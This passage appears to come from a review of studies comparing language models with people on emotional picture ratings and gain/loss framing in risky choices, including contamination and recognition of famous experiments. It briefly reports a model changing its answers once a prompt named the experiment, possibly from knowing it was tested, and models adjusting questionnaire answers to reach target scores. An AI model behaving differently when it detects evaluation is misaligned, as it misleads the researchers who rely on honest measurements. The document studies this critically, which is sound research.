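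The rating procedure may also affect how closely models match people. In Ogg and colleagues' study, GPT-4o reached 0.81 for arousal on OASIS, while the best of the 17 mostly newer models that Ridoy and colleagues tested reached 0.71 on the same pictures. Ogg and colleagues asked about one scale at a time and averaged 20 answers per picture. Ridoy and colleagues took one answer per picture, which had to give valence and then arousal, so each model already had its own valence rating in context when it rated arousal. Neither study shows which difference was responsible for the gap.

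Including examples of human ratings in the prompt can bring a model's ratings closer to people's. When Alrasheed and colleagues included 14 rated pictures, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.72 to 0.80 for arousal but barely changed for valence. Part of the gap may therefore come from how a model interprets "arousal" or uses the scale. In *Can ChatGPT rate body-related images like humans?*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found that examples improved agreement on 80 pictures of bodies, though not consistently.

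### The right order at the wrong level

A correlation is blind to some kinds of error. If *m* is a model's rating and *h* the human average, then for any constant *a* and any positive *b*,

correlation(*a* + *b* × *m*, *h*) = correlation(*m*, *h*).

Adding a point to all of a model's ratings, or stretching them, doesn't change their correlation with people's ratings. In Ridoy and colleagues' data, for example, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 27B have almost the same correlation with people's valence ratings (0.87 and 0.86), but Qwen's ratings are on average 0.48 points above people's and Gemma's are 0.02 points below.

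The concordance correlation is stricter. With *s* for standard deviations and bars for averages, it is

2 × *r* × *s*ₘ × *s*ₕ / (*s*ₘ² + *s*ₕ² + (*m̄* − *h̄*)²),

where *r* is the ordinary correlation. It reaches 1 only if the ratings also match in level and spread. For valence it ranged from 0.73 to 0.89 across the 17 models, compared with 0.84 to 0.92 for the ordinary correlation. Spread was a large part of the problem. When people's average rose by one point, the models' ratings rose by between 1.04 and 1.39 points, so every model exaggerated the differences between pictures.

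The model with the highest correlation can also have one of the larger errors. Of the seven models Nowicki and colleagues tested on the NAPS valence scale, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest correlation with people's ratings (0.93), but its ratings differed from the human average by a mean of 1.23 points. InternVL 3.5 8B had the lowest correlation (0.83) but a smaller mean error of 1.05 points. The models generally overestimated how strongly people would react. Romeo and Testolin found that GPT-4o also did this when asked about single emotions such as fear and disgust, especially for pictures that evoked strong reactions.

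Nowicki and colleagues also tried 13 variations of their prompt on two models. The average correlation varied by at most 0.027, while the average error varied by up to 0.34 points. They reasonably conclude that the wording hardly affects the quality of the predictions. But a third of a point is a concern for research on context effects, because a matching photograph moved people's ratings by only about half a point in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

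### Do models see pictures as more pleasant than people do?

Two studies by the same psychologist found opposite differences between GPT models' ratings of pictures and people's. In *Comparing ChatGPT and human ratings of affective images*, Kim (2026) found that ChatGPT-4 rated pictures as less positive and less arousing than people did. The pictures came from MATTER, a set of 540 with disgusting, frightening, neutral, erotic, funny or incongruous content. In *Comparing GPT and Human Affective Evaluations of Social Images*, GPT-4o rated 274 pictures of social interactions as more positive and more arousing than people did. Kim took these pictures from a database of scenes between Chinese adults and collected eight ratings per picture on a nine-point scale.

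The two studies used different pictures, models and human raters, so they can't show by themselves why their results differ in direction. In Ridoy and colleagues' study, changing the model was enough to move the average rating from above people's to below it. The 17 models rated the same pictures on the same scale with the same prompt. People's average valence rating was about 4.33. The models' averages ranged from 4.19 (Qwen3.8-27B) to 4.81 (Qwen3-VL-32B), and 15 of the 17 were above people's.

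A change of pictures is enough too. Here are GPT-4 Turbo's average valence ratings for each category of GAPED, from Alrasheed and colleagues:

| Category | People | GPT-4 Turbo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89.6 | 75.8 | −13.8 |
| Neutral | 55.8 | 50.1 | −5.7 |
| Snakes | 41.5 | 36.2 | −5.3 |
| Spiders | 35.1 | 31.2 | −3.9 |
| Human rights violations | 28.0 | 35.4 | +7.4 |
| Animal mistreatment | 21.3 | 26.9 | +5.6 |

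GPT-4 rated pictures of babies and landscapes more negatively than people did, and pictures of cruelty more positively. A researcher who used only one of these groups could therefore mistake the model's error on that group for a general bias. Some of the error on the pictures of cruelty came from misreading them. In one case, GPT-4 didn't recognize that a picture showed a killing.

Stretching or compressing the scale produces such reversals automatically. If a model's ratings follow *m* = *a* + *b* × *h*, its average error on a set of pictures is

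*a* + (*b* − 1) × *h̄*,

which depends on how pleasant the set is unless *b* is exactly 1. For Claude Opus 5 on OASIS, *b* is 1.18 and *a* works out at about −0.50. On this line, the model would rate a picture that people place at 2 about 0.1 points too low, and one that they place at 6 about 0.6 points too high. GPT-4 Turbo mostly had the opposite tendency on GAPED, where its ratings had a standard deviation of 19.0 and people's had one of 25.2.

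The effect of the rating scale is harder to judge, because none of these studies had one model rate the same pictures on two numerical scales. The disagreement between Kim's studies therefore needs no special explanation, and we can't safely generalize that models are more positive than people. The OASIS results support, at most, the claim that most current models rate the pictures in that set slightly more positively than people do.

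### Too little disagreement

Correlations with human averages also don't measure how much individuals differ. Suppose half of a group rates a spider 2 and the other half rates it 6. A model that answers 4 in all twenty runs would match the group's average, although no person gave that answer.

Something like this happens in practice, though less starkly. Ogg and colleagues found that simulated participants differed less from one another than people did on every scale they tested, and Romeo and Testolin found the same for their models. Responses in the second study often described the ratings as guesses about how people typically react, even though the prompt told the models to "pretend to be a human subject". GPT-4o's errors were also larger for pictures on which people disagreed more. Repeated runs thus look more like repeated informed guesses about a typical person's reaction than like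 ratings from many different people.

Studies word the question differently. Nowicki and colleagues asked how strongly a picture would affect an average person, which explicitly calls for a prediction. In a master's thesis, *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, Suominen (2026) instead asked both GPT-4 and 519 people how much a picture or video "makes you feel" a given emotion, and also found close agreement. Identical wording makes the comparison fairer, but a model can still answer such a question by predicting what people would say.

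### Could the models have memorized the ratings?

Memorization is a greater worry for word ratings than for picture ratings, since a published table lists each word next to its score. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) compared GPT-4o with people on 13,914 words and found high correlations for valence, although the model's ratings had a considerably different distribution. A model that had simply copied the table would also have reproduced the distribution, but partial memory could still help it put the words in the right order.

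*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains that a model's success on words whose ratings were in its training data is no evidence that it will succeed on other words. It suggests searching the training data of fully open models for the ratings, using sets of ratings that were very unlikely to be in the training data, or applying methods that detect whether a model has seen a particular text.

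Memorization is a less likely explanation for pictures, because a model would have to connect a score with the picture itself. NAPS is available only on request, so Romeo and Testolin consider it extremely unlikely that their models had seen the pictures in training. Ridoy and colleagues compared six models on 450 NAPS pictures and on the public OASIS set. The median correlation for valence was 0.89 on NAPS and 0.90 on OASIS. If the models had relied heavily on memory of OASIS, its correlation should be higher than the NAPS one by a wider margin.

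### What isolated ratings leave open

Even perfect agreement with people on isolated items would not show whether context affects a model's ratings. A model could match people on every picture shown alone and then rate a neutral one two points lower after a series of sad ones, while the ratings of a model that matches people poorly could barely change with context. A high correlation within a series of ratings would not rule out a context effect either, since a prime that lowered every rating by one point would leave the correlation unchanged. Researchers have to vary the context to measure its influence, as they have done with ratings of monetary gains and losses and with words rated beside pictures.

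Isolated ratings are still useful for choosing materials. Priming experiments often need neutral targets, and a picture that people rate as neutral may not be rated as neutral by a particular model. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo rated the snakes about five points more negatively than people did.

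## Choices described as gains or as losses

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 several of the problems that Kahneman and Tversky had used to develop prospect theory. In one pair, the gain version started with a hypothetical $1,000 and offered another $500 for certain or a 50% chance of another $1,000. The loss version started with $2,000 and offered a certain loss of $500 or a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The final totals are the same in both versions, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-3 chose the gamble with a probability of 0.52 in the gain version and 0.62 in the loss version, a framing gap of 10 percentage points.

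Another pair produced a much larger shift. GPT-3's probability of choosing an 80% chance of $4,000 over a guaranteed $3,000 was only 0.28, but its probability of choosing the gamble was 0.69 when the same sums were losses. Psychologists call this the reflection effect. It differs from a framing effect because winning $3,000 and losing $3,000 are different outcomes, which a chooser can reasonably treat differently. Some studies of newer models use "framing" for both effects.

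### Six models that answer directly

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand published a larger test, with 11,519 choices by six models released in 2024 and 2025, all answering without a reasoning step. The four scenarios put at risk 600 people in a disease outbreak, a reserve fund of $600,000, 600 pieces of city equipment in a storm, or 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third of what is at risk for certain, and the gamble saves either everything or nothing. For the outbreak and the storm, the gamble succeeds one time in three, so the two options are equally good on average. For the fund and the wildfire, the chance of success is between 10% and 50%, and at the midpoint of that range the gamble is slightly worse on average.

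The original scenarios describe the outbreak and the fund as gains and the storm and the wildfire as losses. To separate wording from topic, Chandramouli and Gernand wrote a mirrored version of each, so that "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain". Each model answered each version 30 times, which gives 120 runs per wording. In other runs the models could first open information cards about the options. Here are the results for both:

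| Model | Safe choices, gains (no cards) | Safe choices, losses (no cards) | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

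(The gaps are in percentage points, computed before rounding.)

Without cards, every model chose the safe option much more often under gain wording than under loss wording, as people usually do. The gap was at least 23 percentage points in every model for both the original and the mirrored scenarios, so the choice of topics can't explain it. The models' choices were mostly similar under gain wording but differed under loss wording, where Llama 4 Maverick chose the safe option 5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it 70% of the time.

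The gap without cards also depended on the scenarios' exact phrasing. Two paraphrases of each original scenario kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording, but the gap still varied by 7 to 50 points across the three versions, depending on the model. A ranking of models based on one version could easily change with another.

### What the information cards changed

Each scenario had seven cards, covering cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. The model named up to two, three or four cards, read them and then chose. Of the 18 gaps measured with cards, 17 were smaller than the same model's gap without them. But only Qwen3's gap with two cards and GPT-4.1's with four met the 10-point standard for a negligible effect.

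Most of the cards favor the safe option over the gamble, so the results don't establish that information makes models less dependent on wording. In the outbreak, for example, the safe program works immediately and has mild, well-documented side effects, whereas the gamble takes about two weeks to work and could have unknown side effects. Only the benefits card gives a reason to gamble, and models opened the worst-case card most often. With cards, the models chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, which left almost no room for an increase. The cards could therefore noticeably raise the share of safe choices only under loss wording, which would shrink the gap between the two wordings even if the models remained just as sensitive to wording.

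Gemini 2.5 Flash may have remained about as sensitive to wording with four cards as without cards, although its gap between gain and loss wording fell from 27 percentage points to 7. Chandramouli and Gernand also estimated how the wording changed the *odds* of a safe choice, which are the probability of choosing the safe option divided by the probability of gambling. Loss wording divided Gemini's odds by about 8 in both conditions. The same change in odds moves a percentage less when it starts near 100%. Dividing the odds by 8 takes a model from 80% safe choices to 33%, but from 98% only to 86%. The estimate for four cards is imprecise, with an interval from about 2 to 30, so Gemini's sensitivity may have changed somewhat in either direction.

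The cards also gave the models both descriptions of the same outcome. The benefits card for the outbreak mentions the 200 people saved, and the worst-case card mentions the 400 not saved. In DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions alone shrank people's framing gap, so the cards could have worked the same way.

Part of the drop between no cards and two cards may come from the prompt, since models answered in two steps when they had cards and in one step when they didn't. The format stayed the same from two cards to four, and the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini. That growth came from more gambling under loss wording, so a push toward safety can't explain it, and Chandramouli and Gernand don't offer another explanation.

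For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the outbreak scenario described in deaths. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs of that scenario and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose it in at least 96% of runs in every other scenario. The outbreak scenario closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, so these models may have learned the well-known pattern of answers, or they may respond strongly to any mention of deaths. GPT-4o-mini did poorly in a different scenario, choosing the safe option in only 19 of 90 runs when the fund would lose $400,000 for certain.

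### The student comparison

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards each time:

| Cards opened | Safe choices, gains | Safe choices, losses | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 69% (77 of 112) | 49% (105 of 213) | 19 | 8 to 30 |
| 2 or 3 | 66% (47 of 71) | 70% (35 of 50) | −4 | −18 to 12 |
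| 4 | 67% (142 of 213) | 61% (81 of 133) | 6 | −6 to 17 |

The order was fixed and each topic had only one wording, so it isn't safe to conclude that the first row shows an ordinary human framing effect or that reading more removed it in the other rows, though the results look that way. Students were also opening fewer cards by the time they reached the losses (all four in 34% of decisions, down from 54%), perhaps because they were tired or bored.

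The students also chose how many cards to open, so the rows compare different kinds of decisions and partly different people. Someone who opens four cards may be more careful to begin with. Combining the rows avoids this problem, though not the others. Across all 792 decisions, students chose the safe option 67% of the time for gains and 56% for losses.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

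Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared them with ordinary conversational models. They tested 20 models (six of them training checkpoints from one family, Olmo 3) and 360 US adults on three pairs of options:

- a 33% chance of $100, or a 34% chance of $96
- an 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain
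- a 10% chance of $7, or a 20% chance of $4

In the loss version, the same sums were losses.

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually chose whichever option was better on average. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent that always does so. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.14 for people. No leading model behaved much like the human group. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

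Ge and colleagues report that conversational models were highly sensitive to "gain/loss framing" and reasoning models were not. They also found, to their surprise, that people were much closer to the reasoning models in this respect. However, their loss version changes the outcomes as well as the wording, so it tests for reflection. Their measure is also very different from a framing gap:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |*p*gain − (1 − *p*loss)|,

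where *p* is the share of choices that go to one particular option in a pair. A score of 1 means that the choices for losses are the exact reverse of the choices for gains. Four imaginary choosers facing the $5,000 gamble and the sure $3,500 show what this rewards:

| Chooser | Takes the gamble, gains | Takes the gamble, losses | Framing gap | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better average | 100% | 0% | −100 | 1 |
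| Plays safe with gains, gambles with losses | 0% | 100% | +100 | 1 |
| Always plays safe | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

The second chooser shows the most extreme pattern that prospect theory predicts and gets a perfect score, while the third isn't affected by gains and losses and gets a zero. So a conversational model's low score doesn't show that it would gamble more under loss wording. People may have done so well because, as a group, they were much less decisive than the models. Like the coin-flipper, any group that splits close to 50–50 on every question scores close to 1.

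Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. In the best fit, people chose almost at random between losses, but the 95% interval for the parameter measuring this randomness ran from 0.01 to 189 on a scale capped at 1,000, so the data provide little information about how people handled losses.

The experiment provides good evidence that reasoning training makes models choose by average payoff. When the prompt stated the odds, the reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B each came much closer to the payoff-maximizing agent than their conversational versions did. The open reasoning models lost much of that advantage when they had to infer the odds from a list of past payoffs.

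### Does reasoning remove the effect?

In all three of Ge and colleagues' pairs, one option is better on average, so a model that does the arithmetic has a reason to choose it. In the disease problem the averages are equal, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either option. A reasoning model could do very well on the first kind of problem and still choose differently depending on the wording in the second.

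Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, used problems of the second kind. Each scenario offered a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option, scored 0, 1 and 2 for risk, with the same average payoff. Two of the five models tested were reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its thinking mode on. The risks both took differed greatly between the gain and loss versions. In a scenario about a championship game, o3's average risk score was 1.64 points higher in the loss version. In one about changing careers, it was 0.48 points lower, and the other four models also took less risk in the loss version. Claude's shifts were similar with thinking mode on and off (1.68 and 1.80 points for the game, −0.60 and −0.56 for the career change).

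Not all of these shifts are framing effects. In the championship scenario, the team is tied in the gain version and 15 points behind in the loss version, and a coach who is 15 points behind with two minutes left has good reason to take risks. When Payne replaced the stories with purely mathematical descriptions, GPT-4o and o3 no longer showed the pattern. Payne concludes that the effect comes from the language of the scenarios, but it could also come from the situations described.

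Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones on 30 management scenarios covering six biases. The reasoning models were no less biased overall, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias. On the five framing scenarios, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction from that expected of people. However, that expectation came from the benchmark that supplied the scenarios, and five scenarios are too few to say much about framing in general.

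The most favorable result for reasoning models comes from the open model gpt-oss-120B. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), it almost always chose the sure option under both wordings of the classic scenario, unless the prompt named the experiment. The sure and risky options have the same expected outcome in that scenario, so the model avoided a framing gap even though comparing expected outcomes couldn't determine the choice. But because it chose the sure option nearly 100% of the time under both wordings, it could still have some sensitivity to framing that its choices don't show.

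### Forty-five models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million responses. In one of their framing examples, the model must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive. Choosing the second therefore counts as biased. A model's resistance score is the share of its responses that are not biased in this sense.

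For framing, the scores ranged from 0.132 for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.941 for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Reasoning models did better than conversational models of the same family and size, though for the largest Llama models the difference was tiny:

| Family and size | Conversational model | DeepSeek-R1 reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.132 | 0.355 |
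| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.358 | 0.686 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.365 | 0.826 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.602 | 0.865 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.415 | 0.705 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.697 | 0.717 |

(The conversational Llama models are versions 3.1 and 3.3, respectively.)

Knipper and colleagues found no comparable advantage for reasoning models on the other biases. The surgeon example suggests why framing might be different, since a model only has to subtract 11 from 100 to compare the two surgeons. But the surgeons really do differ, so these scores aren't framing gaps, and a low score can reflect a failure to convert one percentage into another. Irrelevant answers can also raise a model's score because they count as "not biased".

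The benchmark has a separate score for "prospect theory" bias, but that score doesn't measure framing. In its example, a model counts as biased if it prefers 100 coins for certain to a gamble worth 150 on average. Such a model may just be cautious, and its choices would be consistent if it were equally cautious under every wording. Overall, models gave biased answers 17.8% to 57.3% of the time, but each figure averages a model's results over all eight biases, so it is weak evidence about framing in particular.

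### A vote on survival

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) covered even more models but only one problem. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine a vote in which anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough other people also choose B. Each model answered each of two versions 20 times, for a total of 3,280 responses. The models chose B 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other.

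Wang and Zhang present the versions as logically equivalent, and include a table of outcomes to demonstrate it. The wording of the prompts doesn't quite support this:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | Every living human must choose A or B | Doesn't say who votes |
| Voting for A | "If you choose option A, you will survive" | Never says directly that A is always safe |
| B gets less than half the votes | You die if you chose B | "those who chose Option B will die" |
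| B gets more than half | Doesn't say what happens to B voters | "everyone will survive" |
| An exact tie | Outside the condition for dying | Not covered by either rule |

A careful reader can infer that both versions have the same outcomes, except in a tie, which hardly matters in a vote by all of humanity. But scenario A states that A is safe and never mentions that everyone could survive, while scenario B does the reverse. The prompts therefore differ in which facts they state as well as in how they describe them. The disease problem's partial descriptions have the same weakness. The vote also isn't a choice between gains and losses, since both versions mention surviving and dying.

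Even so, 64.5 points is a large shift for such a change. All 11 model families shifted in the same direction. Mistral's models shifted the most, from 0% to 100%, and DeepSeek's the least, from 25% to 35%, which could be chance. The total includes the roughly 8% of responses that contained no usable choice. Claude models, for instance, never chose B in scenario A and never chose A in scenario B, but gave no usable answer about a quarter of the time in each. The temperature was 0.1, low enough to turn a modest preference into nearly unanimous choices.

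Models that reasoned before answering shifted less. They chose B 0.3% of the time in scenario A and 25.4% in scenario B, compared with 5.4% and 81.1% for models that didn't reason. This is again a problem where reasoning favors one answer, at least for a voter who cares only about surviving, because A is safe however others vote. The comparison was exploratory and involved different models, so it can't show that reasoning caused the difference. Wang and Zhang didn't run the vote with people, so their study can't show whether the models' shift is unusually large.

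### How large the effect is next to people's

Chandramouli and Gernand's gaps without cards give the best comparison with people. Most large studies of people find a framing gap of 22 to 26 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar gap of 27 points, and the other five models had larger gaps of 41 to 79 points. Much of the difference comes from gain wording. People choose the sure gain about 63% of the time, while these models chose it at least 83% of the time, which left more room for that rate to drop under loss wording.

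Comparing one model with a group of people is a little unfair, however, because people who always play safe or always gamble reduce the group's gap. A single model's runs resemble repeated answers from one person, whose gap could be anywhere from 0 to 100. But averaging the six models gives a gap of 56 points, which is still above the human level. The scenarios also differ from those in the human studies, and the students who did see them answered under conditions too different to give a reliable figure.

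A model can also be sensitive to wording without changing its choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model designed for fast decisions that gives each option a probability and returns the most likely one. On a classic framing problem, Jev chose the sure option 100% of the time under gain wording and 97% under loss wording, a gap of 3 points. Yet loss wording raised the probability Jev gave the gamble by 34 points on average. If Jev sampled its answers from those probabilities, its framing gap would be larger than people's usually is. In an edited version of the problem, loss wording instead lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points, and Jev chose the sure option every time.

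The evidence that framing affects models more than people is therefore strongest for conversational models from 2024 and 2025 that answer directly. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* that wording can also change the advice models give. Reasoning models do better when a calculation identifies the best answer, but the evidence on them is limited and mixed when the options are equally good on average. A fair test would give them Chandramouli and Gernand's mirrored scenarios.

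## Whether models recognize the famous experiments

In the disease problem, a model may prefer the sure program when it reads about lives saved and the gamble when it reads about deaths. It may be sensitive to wording in general, or it may have learned this particular problem. Textbooks and papers have reprinted the problem and its result since 1981, so the model's training data almost certainly contains both. Researchers call this overlap between training and test material contamination.

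Contamination could produce a framing gap on the disease problem or hide one. A model may reproduce the well-known reversal, or it may answer consistently because so many texts explain that the two versions are equivalent. Either result is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles other choices.

The objection concerns text *about* the experiments. A model could also learn a sensitivity to gains and losses from ordinary human writing, which would be a general framing effect even though it too came from the training data.

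Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised the same objection to simulations in which groups of models settle on shared conventions. They gave 14 models a description of the underlying game, in which two players earn points by choosing the same word, and asked whether it reminded them of any theory in social science. Most of the models identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who had run the simulations, accept in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that contamination matters but argue that it doesn't rule out studying real group behavior. They have a point, since a player who had never heard of coordination games would also repeat a word that had just earned points. A model that can name an experiment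 hasn't necessarily used that knowledge to choose its answer.

### How much test material models can identify

Psychological test material, including pictures, is clearly in the training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four common questionnaires and found that the models could recall the questions, score them, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. *GenPT* (2026) showed multimodal models pictures from classic tests in which people interpret an image, and asked whether each came from a famous psychology test. It found strong evidence that the models had learned the pictures' origins, their standard interpretations and how psychologists score the responses.

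The largest audit, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), covers 576 studies that used models to simulate social behavior. Given the studies' instructions, six recent models correctly inferred the purpose 65.2% of the time overall and about 43% of the time for studies of cognitive bias. In a pilot with older models and 39 papers, the overall rate was 50.8%, though the two sets of studies differ. Recognition can also affect results. In one simulation of friendships and enmities, the share of outcomes that fit the theory fell by 26 percentage points when the prompts were rewritten so that they no longer revealed it.

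In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much less recognition. They gave models the materials of published experiments, mostly on commonsense reasoning, and asked for the title of the source paper. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 29 of 175 exactly right. In the three models that recognized the most, how close the model came to the right title was not significantly related to how well it matched people's answers (correlations of 0.10 to 0.12). But naming the exact title is far harder than guessing what an experiment is about, and few of these experiments are as well known as the disease problem.

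### Naming the experiment

For *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, published in September 2026, the independent researcher Joy Bose varied what the prompt revealed instead of asking models what they recognized, which is indirect. In half of the runs, the prompt named the experiment, for instance as a study of anchoring bias, and in the other half it presented the same task as routine. Half of the runs used the textbook version, and half used a new version with the same structure but invented content. The new version of the framing task replaced the disease with a fictional logistics failure.

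Bose also varied the persona, a sentence at the start of the prompt that describes the model's character. One persona was "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly". Another was "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". A third of the runs had no persona.

The framing test used one model, gpt-oss-120B, with about 160 answers per wording in each condition. Here are the framing gaps in percentage points:

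| Scenario | Experiment named? | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | No | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| New scenario | No | 2 | 4 | −14 |
| Disease problem | Yes | 62 | 56 | −32 |
| New scenario | Yes | 79 | 54 | −46 |

Without a persona, the model's choices barely differed between gain and loss wording until the prompt named the experiment. It then chose the sure option in the disease problem 99% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording.

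The named new scenario produced the largest gap, while the unnamed disease problem produced a gap of 2 points. Simple recall of the textbook result can't explain this pattern, because a model repeating a memorized answer should show the largest gap on the disease problem and should need only the problem's text to produce it.

Several explanations for the gap remain. The model may have learned what framing experiments are supposed to show and reproduced it. It may have changed its behavior because the prompt revealed that it was in a test, or it may have treated the word "framing" as an instruction. Bose proposes, but has not yet run, a test with false labels, such as calling the framing problem an anchoring study. The gap would remain if mentioning any experiment is enough to cause it, and disappear if the particular label matters.

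The larger gap on new content is weak evidence, because each type of content had only one scenario. The pattern also didn't hold under the agreeable persona, where the gap was 56 points for the disease problem and 54 for the new scenario.

When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model chose the sure option almost every time, which could hide some sensitivity to framing. The disagreeable persona helps to check this because it lowered the share of sure choices to about half under both wordings, leaving room for a gap to appear. The gap was only 4 points for the disease problem, and for the new scenario it ran in the opposite direction from people's. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the persona may have changed how the model handles risk, so a small framing effect is still possible.

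When the prompt named the experiment, the disagreeable persona reversed the gap. The model may simply have followed an instruction to be contrary by doing the opposite of what such experiments usually find. Bose likewise cautions that the persona results show the effect of two particular sentences, not the effect of a personality trait on bias.

### The other four effects

Naming the experiment similarly influenced conformity. In the classic test, a participant judges the length of lines after several other people have all given the same wrong answer. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group in 83% of the critical trials with lines and 39% with invented symbols. In some of these answers, it stated the correct line but then gave the group's answer.

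The clearest sign of recall came from another model, Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt named the experiment and gave the model the agreeable persona, it conformed 46% of the time on the textbook task but only 4% on the new one. The difficulty of the new task could explain part of that drop, since the Llama models made more errors on it even without a group to follow.

The remaining effects, which Bose tested only on gpt-oss-120B, didn't depend on the label in this way:

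- **Anchoring**, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, was zero for real facts and nearly total for invented quantities, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. For an invented quantity the number is the only information available, so using it may be reasonable.
- **Sunk cost**, the tendency to continue a project because of money already spent, never exceeded 2 points.
- **Favoritism toward one's own group** was hard to measure because the model refused to answer up to 24% of the time, at very different rates across conditions.

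A single "bias score" for gpt-oss-120B would average over all of this and describe none of it.

### Jev on original and edited problems

Imperatrice and colleagues took a simpler approach in their October 2026 study of the decision model Jev. They gave it classic problems in both their original and edited versions, without naming the experiments. For framing, they collected 500 answers to each wording of each version, half with the options in reverse order.

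The 3-point gap in Jev's choices on the original problem disappeared in the edited version. All 15 of the choices behind that gap came when the gamble was first in the list. The probabilities changed much more. Jev's reported confidence implies roughly these average probabilities for the sure option:

| Version | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 60% |
| Edited | 69% | 79% |

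The change of direction between the two versions would make sense if Jev had learned the human pattern from text about the original problem. But the versions also differ in content, and comparing only one of each can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of the particular story.

Another task in the same study shows that a single edited problem can be misleading. Jev had to judge whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation *and* belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely, because everyone who fits it also fits the first. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 runs and the edited version incorrectly in all 500. From these results alone, Jev appears to have learned to avoid the error only in the famous problem.

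Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more versions. Jev was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 responses, but it was always right on eleven versions and always wrong on nine. If the researchers had tested only one of those eleven, they would have concluded that Jev's success carries over to unfamiliar material. The single edited framing problem could be just as unrepresentative.

### Large gaps in newly written scenarios

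Chandramouli and Gernand provide the best evidence against the recall explanation. They found gaps of 27 to 79 points in six models without naming the experiment. Some of their loss scenarios involve city equipment or a forest, so a memorized response to "400 people will die" can't explain the whole effect.

However, all four of their scenarios put 600 units at risk and offer to save a third of them for certain, as the disease problem does. A model could respond to that structure even when the story is new. Ge and colleagues also wrote their problems to resemble classic ones without copying them, but the problems are still close to the originals. Their choice between an 80% chance of $5,000 and a sure $3,500 is a small change from the well-known choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000.

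Research on coding tests shows why changing the surface details of a famous experiment may not be enough to stop models from recognizing it. *Soft contamination* searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for passages with nearly the same meaning as test questions but different wording, which filters that match strings of words miss. It found such passages for 76% of the questions in one coding benchmark and all of those in another. In controlled experiments, training on such passages raised test scores by up to 22 percentage points.

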